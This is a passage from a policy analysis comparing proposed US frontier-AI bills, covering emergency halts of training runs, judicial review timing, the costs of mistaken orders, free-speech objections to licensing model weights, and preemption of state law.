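The bill makes no exception for classified evidence at the hearing. If the agency refused to let Northgate see the intercepted message, the Secretary would have to do without it and would probably rely on the power readings. This would protect Northgate from secret accusations, but it might make the agency reluctant to report what it knew.

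Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would take its evidence to the federal district court in Washington while the run continued. Northgate could challenge the evidence before anyone stopped its work. If the department won, the halt would last 45 days. How soon the court ruled would depend on the judge. Anthropic's injunction against the Pentagon took 27 days to obtain, though a judge can act within a day or two in an emergency if the law allows it.

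Suppose Northgate uses 300,000 chips, each doing 4×10^14 useful operations a second, for a total of about 10^25 operations a day. If the run is at 80% of the cap when the agency reports it, it will pass the cap about 19 days later. A judge who took 27 days to rule would be about eight days too late.

Suppose the report was wrong. Under the FRONTIER Act, Northgate could ask the Secretary to withdraw the order and would get an answer within 14 days. A full 45-day halt could idle its chips for 324 million chip-hours, worth $648 million at an assumed $2 an hour, though the loss would be smaller if the company used the chips for other work. The bill offers no compensation. The Secretary would have to publish a decision to withdraw the order, but if the order expired, the public might never hear about the mistake. Under Anthropic's draft, a false report would leave Northgate with legal fees and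 might damage its reputation.

Whether to stop a run before or after a judge rules depends partly on how reliable the agency's reports are. Suppose that waiting for a judge would cause $1 billion in expected harm if the report were true, and that a mistaken halt would cost $648 million. Stopping the run first is cheaper on average if the report has more than about a 39% chance of being right (648 ÷ (648 + 1,000) ≈ 0.39). If waiting would cause $10 billion in harm, the threshold falls to about 6%. Nobody knows these figures in advance, and an agency could exaggerate both the danger and its own confidence. Records of its past mistakes would help the Secretary judge how much to trust it.

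A seven-day hold that lapsed unless a judge extended it, as with emergency surveillance, would still let the Secretary stop the run immediately. But Northgate would lose seven days of work to a false report instead of 45.

### The free-speech argument

Opponents of licensing argue that requiring official permission to release a model's weights is censorship. They compare posting weights online to publishing source code, which courts treated as speech in the encryption cases. American courts are also very suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

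The main argument against treating model weights as speech is that people read source code but not weights. The government can also regulate what a program does even if the program is partly speech. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that software for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the software did. An order based on a model's ability to break into computers could be defended on similar grounds. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that a chatbot's answers were speech.

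The free-speech argument is strongest for a researcher who gives weights away with a paper explaining them, and weaker for a company that keeps the weights secret and sells access. A cap on training is even less like a ban on publishing, though a developer might compare compute to a newspaper's paper and ink. The Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink in 1983 because it singled out the press. A cap would be easier to defend if it applied equally to all developers, regardless of the opinions in a model's output.

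Neither House bill requires developers to get permission to release a model. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to register and pay a fee, but it does not let officials refuse a registration. Its emergency orders are more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. In 1965 the Supreme Court allowed film censorship only if the censor went to court quickly and proved its case there. Anthropic's draft resembles that procedure. If releasing weights counts as speech, a 45-day order without ordinary court review would be hard to defend, which is another reason to involve a judge within days.

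### Fear of regulation and fear of its absence

Some of the opposition is about who would use the new powers. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic is "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than that it cannot enforce them against everyone. IFP wants any new policy to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that officials or a few companies could easily misuse. But it warns that if policymakers do nothing until a serious accident, public anger could produce much harsher rules.

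Others fear that regulation would protect the largest companies. Axios reported in December that White House adviser David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". 陈 calculates that the thresholds in Anthropic's June proposals would cover only five companies, and argues that established firms could adapt to the rules more cheaply than newcomers. Small firms would be exempt, so the cost would fall mainly on newcomers that had grown large enough to compete with the established firms.

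Supporters of stronger rules worry that a weak federal law would replace better state ones. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override state laws on safety reports, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic's draft would also stop states from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk, and it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators. Hashim argues that only Congress could then strengthen the rules, and that it would act too slowly for a technology changing this fast. But he considers Anthropic's draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI systems that do AI research.

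Officials delayed or withdrew several models in 2026 without a new law, so developers would still face government control if all the bills were rejected. The FRONTIER Act is meant to limit such ad hoc action by making its procedure the only lawful way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over a restriction imposed any other way.

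This clause might not have stopped the June export controls. The administration could have cited concern about foreign access to a hacking tool, without claiming that a catastrophe was imminent. The request to delay GPT-5.6 would be an even harder case, because OpenAI would have had to sue over something it had agreed to. Congress could cover cases like the export controls by applying the procedure to any order that stops a model on safety or security grounds.

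A congressional override would give Congress less control than it seems to. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress has had to pass a new law to cancel an executive decision, and the president can veto it. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to lift a restriction on a model. It would have more control if restrictions ended after a few months unless it voted to continue them.
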